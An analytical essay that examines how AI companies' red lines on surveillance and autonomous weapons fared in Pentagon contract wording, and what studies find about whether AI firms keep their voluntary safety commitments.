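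The refusal probably did more to keep Anthropic out of the uses that worried it than to prevent those uses. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and several competitors accepted the "any lawful use" term.

The next company to refuse may also face worse consequences. Until September, a supplier could reasonably have assumed that the government had to suspect it of something like sabotage before calling it a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a small firm that earns most of its money from the Pentagon would probably accept similar terms, because refusing them would likely put it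 out of business.

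## How contract wording decides what a red line forbids

On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, which had refused to drop its red lines, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Fortune (2026) noted that Sam Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's stand only hours before announcing the deal. OpenAI's red lines were close in substance to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had accepted contract wording that gave the Pentagon much more latitude.

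### From a policy to a contract

A usage policy binds a customer only if the customer agrees to it. Most customers accept it unread when they open an account, but a government negotiates its own agreement, which may include the policy, change it or override it. The limits a company publishes on its website therefore may not apply to governments, its most powerful customers.

The two parties can also amend a contract without telling anyone. Tech Policy Press makes this point about Anthropic, noting that a new chief executive or board might quietly revise its limits. In Schelling's example of the house buyer, a third party held the $5,000, but the only other party to a supply contract is the customer, who may well want the limit removed.

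The type of contract also matters, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. The Pentagon reportedly signs many AI deals as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal contracts, so a supplier has only the rights it negotiates. A model may also reach the military inside another firm's product, as Claude did through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The developer's rights then depend partly on its contract with that firm.

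In any type of contract, the parties have to decide whether to forbid an act outright or only where the law already forbids it, and who interprets the wording. The strength of the limit also depends on whether the supplier can see how the customer uses the model, whether it can make the model refuse forbidden requests, and what it can do after a breach.

### One request, three answers

In a hypothetical case, a Pentagon office that protects military bases has bought a year of phone-location records covering two million Americans who live nearby. It asks an AI model to work out where each person goes, score how threatening each one seems, and list the 500 with the highest scores. The office has no warrant, and its lawyers have concluded that it doesn't need one because the data was for sale. Even if 20 people on the list were real threats, the other 480 would be innocent.

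A flat ban forbids a use whether or not lawyers consider it legal. Alex Turner, the researcher who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, drafted such a ban in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Under his wording, nobody may use the company's AI to make individual profiles or risk scores from bulk data about people who are not already specific suspects. His draft explicitly covers purchased data and requires a judge's approval to analyse any particular American.

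If the contract bans unlawful surveillance, the office can go ahead as long as its lawyers' view that the surveillance is lawful stands. But the supplier hasn't promised to serve every lawful purpose, so it could still decline the work or let its model refuse.

An "any lawful use" term also permits the request, and it weakens the supplier's right to decline. If the model refuses, the customer can complain that the supplier failed to deliver what it sold.

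| Request | Flat ban | Ban on unlawful surveillance | "Any lawful use" term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score two million Americans from bought data | Forbidden | Allowed on the lawyers' view, but the supplier may decline | Allowed, and a supplier that blocks it may be in breach |
| Score foreigners from records that happen to include 4,000 Americans | Forbidden for the Americans | Depends on how lawyers read the rules on accidental collection | Same, but harder for the supplier to decline |
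| Track 12 named suspects under a judge's order | Allowed, if the ban exempts court orders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Record two million Americans' calls without a warrant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The three terms differ most where the law has gaps or is out of date, as Amodei said it would be for AI surveillance. Elsewhere, a flat ban can itself do harm. Without its exemption for court orders, the ban would have stopped the tracking of the 12 suspects. Turner needed long definitions to avoid such mistakes, and he had to exempt missile defence from his separate rule on weapons.

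In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language for a contract. The Department of War (2026) made it official policy in Hegseth's January memo, giving officials until 8 July to add the term to every AI contract. It also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memo, argues that the term shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. A supplier might welcome that, since it could then blame the customer for any misuse.

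### What OpenAI announced and what it signed

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the ban. By July 2025 it had a Pentagon contract to build prototypes, and an agreement in February 2026 extended that work to classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) announced three red lines and published part of the contract.

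| Announced red line | Contract wording published on 28 February | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with certain laws and orders | Monitoring under some constraint, and data that is on sale and so arguably not private |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
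| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | Decisions for which nothing requires approval |

The announced red lines are unconditional bans, but the published contract clauses are narrower. Each clause forbids little beyond what existing rules already forbid, and the passage containing them opens by allowing "all lawful purposes". An OpenAI spokesman later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the red lines, which may be true of parts that OpenAI hasn't published.

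The weapons clause depends heavily on the Pentagon's own policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The January memo had also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

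OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence about testing weapons before use dates the directive to January 2023, but the sentence about human control cites "Department policy" without a date. A general clause elsewhere in the contract might close this gap, but as Tillipman says, nobody can assess that without the full agreement.

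The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, whereas it supplies its models only through the cloud. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but less of an obstacle for a system with a reliable link, which could in principle receive its targets from a distant data centre.

### The gap for bought data

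The first version of the surveillance clause covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this would have left out location and web-browsing data bought from commercial sellers. The base-protection office could therefore have made its list by arguing that records sold openly aren't private, and that a project its lawyers had reviewed wasn't "unconstrained".

OpenAI faced an immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. According to Tillipman, Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, two days after publishing the first wording, OpenAI announced an amendment.

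Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. Fortune (2026) gives phone locations and fitness-app data as examples. It also reports that the National Security Agency and two other defence intelligence agencies can't use OpenAI's services unless the parties change the contract.

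The amendment seems to forbid the base-protection request because the tracking would be deliberate, the people are Americans, and the new wording specifically mentions purchased data. Within days of signing, OpenAI had obtained something close to a flat ban on this request.

Tillipman is more skeptical. The prohibition begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving interpretation to the government, and it doesn't define domestic surveillance. She also warns that the word "intentionally" may exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. This is a serious problem for the request about foreigners, because the analysts could truthfully say they weren't looking for the 4,000 Americans. Her objection about interpretation is weaker for bought data, because a government lawyer would have trouble explaining away a sentence that records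 the Pentagon's own understanding. But a lawyer could still call the scoring "base security" instead of surveillance.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March, after the amendment. She objected that the company had announced the deal before properly settling its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The staff letter probably helped improve OpenAI's wording, but it did not keep the companies to a common position. Google, where many of the signatories worked, accepted an "any lawful" term two months later.

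### Seeing the use and stopping it

A limit does little if the supplier can't tell when the customer has crossed it. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users typed. OpenAI says it can check independently that the Pentagon respects OpenAI's red lines, because it runs the model in the cloud with its own "safety stack", a set of filters and monitoring tools that it can update. It also has engineers with security clearance working alongside the military. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, which is plausible at least for its ability to see how the model is used.

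The safety stack could block the base-protection request before the model produced any scores, which a contract clause cannot do. But Tillipman asks which part of the contract prevails if the stack blocks a use that the "all lawful purposes" permission allows. The January memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the permission to prevail. Altman told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good enough models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". His comments suggest that the Pentagon would tolerate the safety stack only as long as it liked the models.

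In June, a White House memorandum went further, requiring national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Read literally, the ban on preventing use could cover a filter that blocks a lawful request. The government might reply that a filter it accepted when it signed the contract doesn't count as a company preventing use, and OpenAI would need that reading to keep its protections intact.

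The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI says the contract document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated.

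It is unclear who is right. A drafting mix-up is believable, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, so OpenAI had to defend its control of the safety stack. The "System Oversight" section of the amended contract of 27 February might show how well OpenAI defended that control, but the government redacted the whole section.

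### What happens after a breach

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Suppose the base-protection office disguises its request as a traffic study, the filters miss it, and OpenAI finds out three weeks later. By then the office has its list, and it would still have the list after OpenAI ended the contract.

Ending the contract would also remove OpenAI's models from every other use, including the cyber defence work it wants to support. A company will hesitate to do that over one list, for the reason Schelling gave when he warned against answering small steps with one very large penalty. A right to suspend only the offending use would be easier to exercise. Turner's framework would let the supplier suspend sensitive uses, and would have a neutral auditor check compliance with the rule on weapons.

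Tillipman explains that under standard federal contracts, a supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. "Other transaction" agreements don't guarantee even that procedure. She also cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A military supplier may therefore be unable to leave when it wants to, and after what happened to Anthropic, it will also expect retaliation if it tries.

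### Google, xAI and the others

Google's classified agreement contains similar-sounding limits in softer words. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes wording that The Information obtained. The parties agree that Google's system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reports.

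This wording restricts the base-protection request much less than OpenAI's amended wording does. "Should not" sounds more like a shared expectation than a prohibition. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the office could comply by having an officer review the list. If Google's filters blocked the request anyway, the government could ask Google to help adjust them. These are reported extracts, and the full contract may contain something firmer, though Google would have good reason to publicise it.

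Google's staff have continued to object to its military contracts. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported in June that a director was leaving over them. In October, the BBC reported that more staff had resigned from Google DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Much less is known about xAI. It reached a deal for classified systems by 23 February, before OpenAI did, and Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted use for "any lawful purpose". Altman, whose company competes with xAI, told his staff he assumed xAI would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The Google and xAI documents released to The Intercept contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the companies have no such section, because The Intercept is still waiting for their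 classified-network contracts.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. It described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gave almost no other terms. Microsoft says it applies its rule against mass surveillance of civilians everywhere, but outsiders can't check whether the rule is in its Pentagon contract. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic.

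On 31 August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a platform Anthropic had once discussed joining (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Civilian agencies may get milder contract terms. In early 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would have stopped AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Lawfare called the substantially revised June draft a dramatic improvement but said it still leaves important terms undefined.

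### Is it better to stay on weaker terms?

OpenAI argues that the military needs strong AI models, that its safeguards protect better than a usage policy alone, and that it wanted to ease tensions between the government and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Supporters of keeping a contract can add that a company without one can't block anything, and that OpenAI improved its wording in three days once it had one.

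The case for signing depends on what the Pentagon would do if OpenAI refused. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Pentagon would make 100 requests a year that cross a red line. A supplier with no limits would stop none of them, OpenAI's safeguards would stop 30, and strict, well-monitored terms would stop 80. Let *q* be the chance that, if OpenAI refuses, the Pentagon gives in and accepts strict terms from some company. Otherwise it uses the supplier with no limits. Refusing then stops 80 × *q* requests on average, so signing stops more if *q* is below 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped only 10 requests, signing would stop more only if *q* were below 12.5 per cent.

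xAI had agreed to supply classified systems before OpenAI signed, so the Pentagon had an alternative and *q* was probably low. It wasn't zero, because Emil Michael was still telling Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close". OpenAI's decision therefore looks defensible if its safety stack works and the Pentagon lets it keep working. The case for signing is even stronger for someone who thinks most military uses of AI are beneficial, because the calculation includes only the bad requests.

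The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, but each company that signs lowers *q* for the next one. Warren cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. So a company that stays for the sake of its safeguards can make it harder for other companies to insist on better ones.

Google's decision to sign is harder to defend on these grounds. So many competitors had signed by April that its refusal would probably have changed little. But if Google must help alter its filters on request and can't veto any lawful use, its participation may not prevent much either. Turner tried the same approach as an employee, staying for a time and offering Google's leaders his framework. They never evaluated it, and he left after Google signed.

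OpenAI could support its argument by publishing how many Pentagon requests its safety stack has blocked and how often it has lifted a block after officials complained. Annual totals would reveal little about any operation. Without these figures, the public has to take OpenAI's word that staying has prevented anything, as The Intercept (2026) complained in March, when the company had released only fragments of the contract.

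## What studies of kept and broken promises find

Outsiders usually check whether an AI company has kept a promise by reading what the company publishes. Their studies are therefore better evidence of what companies promise and disclose than of what they do, though for a few promises there are enough records to trace what the company did.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

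The commitments do not define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. For example, they split the promise to protect unreleased models into three indicators: whether the company keeps a model's weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

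A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers blame the disagreement, which is high for yes-or-no questions, largely on the vague wording of the commitments.

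The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have testers attack models before release | 35% |
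| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% (17% in the study's summary) |

The two figures for protecting weights differ because the summary lists Palantir, a defence software company, among eleven companies that scored zero, while the results table gives it full marks. Protecting weights is the weakest commitment on either figure. Some companies may have scored low because they sensibly kept their defences secret, since describing them in detail would help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

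The highest score is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models but still got full marks for labelling them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

A score of zero may mean only that the researchers found no document, because the companies had mostly promised to do these things, not to publish proof. The average of 53 per cent therefore does not mean that they broke 47 per cent of their promises. Points could also be easy to earn. Every company got one for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, and Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of child abuse.

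The White House commitments contained no red lines, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company would hold back a dangerous model or turn down a contract.

### The July 2026 review

Pause commitments received more attention in the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas that ranged from benchmark results to whistleblower protection. They also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

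No company did better than a C+. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. (The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI was right on the border.)

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index counts companies rather than individual promises, and the four cases differ a good deal. Anthropic had removed its pause commitment. OpenAI had added a competitor clause but kept its halt for Critical models, and it restricted Astra a month after the index came out.

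*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of Google's and xAI's frameworks and found weaker wording without a clear justification. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described the companies as having "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. That description fits Google and xAI better but is unfair to Anthropic, which explained its change at length.

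| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | "Substantially accelerating" compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee decisions | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Says it will update its safety arguments | Says it may, if it considers this necessary |
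| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| xAI | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | May show outside testers unredacted publications |

The researchers accept that a company can weaken a public document while its staff work as carefully as before, or more so. But if the company doesn't explain the change, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or lost interest.

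The index's panel was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This probably matters most for the grades on existential safety, where reviewers rejected whole lines of technical research that the companies rely on. It matters much less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

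### Why the grades differ

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
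|---|---|---|---|
| What they graded | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | The wording of safety frameworks | Policies, tests, incidents, research and governance |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Criteria | 30, yes or no | 65, weighted in advance | 37, weighted by each reviewer |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 out of 4.3 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
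| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic can score 80 per cent in one study and 34 per cent in another because the first compares it with fairly modest promises and the second with the standards of a nuclear plant. Stelling and her colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say the low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. But some of that best practice comes from companies well behind the frontier, which can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on those promises.

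Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but finished well behind it in the index. SaferAI graded only the frameworks. Meta described specific ways AI could cause disaster, while Google often wrote what it "may" do. The index also gave Google credit for other work, such as published research. SaferAI's ranking is better for learning what a company has committed to, and the index is better for judging its safety work as a whole, though the index's reviewers had to combine very different kinds of evidence.

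The studies agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of the other frontier developers, but the studies are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and then ranked G42 third. SaferAI disclosed its role and published its reasons for every score so that readers could check them.

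These grades don't show that companies with better frameworks cause less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how effective the frameworks are, and notes that outsiders have limited means of checking compliance and that there are no standardised audits. There has also been little time to find out, because more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them only in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

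### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Ten months later its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received close to 20 per cent, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI gave the team far less in its quarterly budgets, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. All of them were anonymous sources, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of a later New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share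 as one to two per cent.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later told US senators that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since it dedicated the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. But it also called the new team OpenAI's chief basic research bet on that problem, and safety work is a much wider category. It includes teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which is useful, but few people would have taken that for research on controlling superintelligence.

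The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can say it still has time to keep it.

Keeping the promise also gets easier every year, because it covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year since (an invented rate), 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the total by July 2026. OpenAI may still keep the literal promise, but it seems to have broken the one the team's members thought it had made to them, when giving up the computing power would have been a much bigger sacrifice.

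### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The White House commitments included publishing a report with every significant new public release. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google published a short safety document on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the release.

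Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a report when it made the model generally available. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

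The report was early by Google's definition, because the model did not become generally available until June. But a report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and many had started using this one weeks before the report was published. The definition would also let a company delay a report indefinitely by calling a popular product an experiment. I think most readers would say that Google's position was defensible on the wording of its promise but not on the purpose.

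Wang and colleagues had given Google the point for reporting its safety tests. Their evidence ended three months before the Gemini release, so the score was fair when they awarded it but poorly predicted what Google did next.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one by late 2025. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, had not. Stelling and colleagues do not mention IBM or Samsung in their count. Among the companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

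By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still could not find a framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Both were sixteen months late. The deadline was clear and outsiders could easily check whether companies had met it, but the commitments included no penalty for missing it.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It releases its models' weights, so its customers decide which safety controls to add, and it argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a serious argument about who should control safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral promised to publish a framework and then did not. A developer that cannot take a model back after release has more reason to say in advance what it would not release.

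Judged only by the deadline, xAI would probably count as having kept its word, because it published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and her colleagues also note that xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI could fairly say that a draft does not bind anyone, but it was the draft that met the deadline.

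### Responsible Care

Researchers know much more about promises in older industries. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association adopted in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to sign up to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but faced no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

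Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law already required chemical plants to report their toxic releases to the government, so King and Lenox could follow thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by how toxic each chemical was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier, and after joining they reduced their pollution more slowly, than companies that did not join.

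The comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care was not a success. A study of members alone would have made it look like one, because toxic releases were falling across the industry in those years. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the programme, since non-members could have cleaned up under pressure from its example. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 with data up to 2001. They estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than they would have outside the programme.

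King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A company with a bad record could join and share the programme's good name without paying to clean up. Their study cannot prove this, since it covers only one programme, which had no penalties. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade associations' programmes and found that the worst polluters tended to join those without explicit sanctions, but did not tend to join one that expelled members for breaking its rules. This is consistent with King and Lenox's explanation, though four programmes is a small sample.

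The comparison with AI has limits. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, so a careless company could go unnoticed, while reporters watch the few frontier AI developers closely. Concern for reputation may therefore restrain AI companies more. But the chemical companies' promises concerned pollution that the government was already measuring, and anyone could look up what a plant had released. There is no such public record of how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety team.

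### What compliance research misses

Most of what AI companies do to keep or break their safety promises is private. Researchers surveyed 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had none from outside testers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

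Leaks fill some of the gaps, but unevenly, because a company that was better at deterring its staff from talking would look better in any study that relied on leaks. Kahn's sources were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. At the time, the company's exit agreements threatened departing staff with losing their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI said it had never enforced this and was changing the agreements.

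Companies can also rewrite their promises. If researchers compare a company's conduct with its current policy, the company can improve its record by deleting a commitment it was about to break. For example, Anthropic no longer had its old pause commitment after February 2026, so it could not violate it. A fixed list of criteria like SaferAI's avoids this problem, but it measures how strong a promise is rather than whether the company kept it.

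Many promises have also never been tested. If companies make 100 promises, of which only 10 become expensive to keep, and they break 6 of those 10 and keep the rest, they have kept 94 per cent of all their promises but only 40 per cent of the expensive ones. The second figure is what matters for red lines, but nobody can calculate it for AI companies. In the keep, break or rewrite model, that would require knowing what the company stood to gain each time by crossing the limit.

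The hardest question is what a company would have done without the promise. All sixteen White House signatories published something about what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway to advertise their products. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent in the same study, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum may help its members keep their promises, or it may just attract large companies with more staff to write reports.

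Causes are equally hard to separate when researchers compare kinds of oversight. Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software to the laboratories' voluntary commitments, and warned that the sample could not show whether oversight weakens because AI becomes more capable or because the companies designed weak rules for themselves. Gallagher argues more confidently in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies which write their own rules and judge their own performance will predictably weaken those rules under competition. The record fits her argument, but it would also fit the explanation that more capable models made the old promises harder to keep.

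A study like King and Lenox's would need similar companies that did not make the promise, but nearly every leading Western developer signed the Seoul commitments. The closest comparison is among four companies in the Future of Life Institute's index that have no framework of their own. Mistral and Z.ai signed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The reviewers gave each pair one F and one D− for safety frameworks. Signing made no visible difference to their grades, but four companies prove very little, particularly as the three Chinese ones had also signed a domestic set of safety commitments.

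## Who can hold a company to its word

The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care faced no explicit penalty for ignoring its codes, and AI companies made most of their promises on the same terms. Lawmakers have since set penalties for breaking some of those promises, and outside evaluators, directors, shareholders and staff also have some power over the companies. The people who can see the most of what a company does generally have the least power to punish it.

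### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The act makes the framework enforceable but lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

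New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Duty tied to the framework | Publish it and comply with it | Much the same | Signatories write one, follow it and give the EU's AI Office a copy |
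| Rewriting it | Allowed, with the new text and reasons published within 30 days | Much the same | Allowed, with a log of changes and reasons, if it still meets the code |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
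| Power to stop a release | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

A $1 million fine would matter little to a company weighing a $200 million contract, unless a court counted many violations. In the keep, break or rewrite model, SB 53 probably raises the chance that a breach is discovered more than it raises the loss that follows, because it protects whistleblowers and makes companies file reports with the state.

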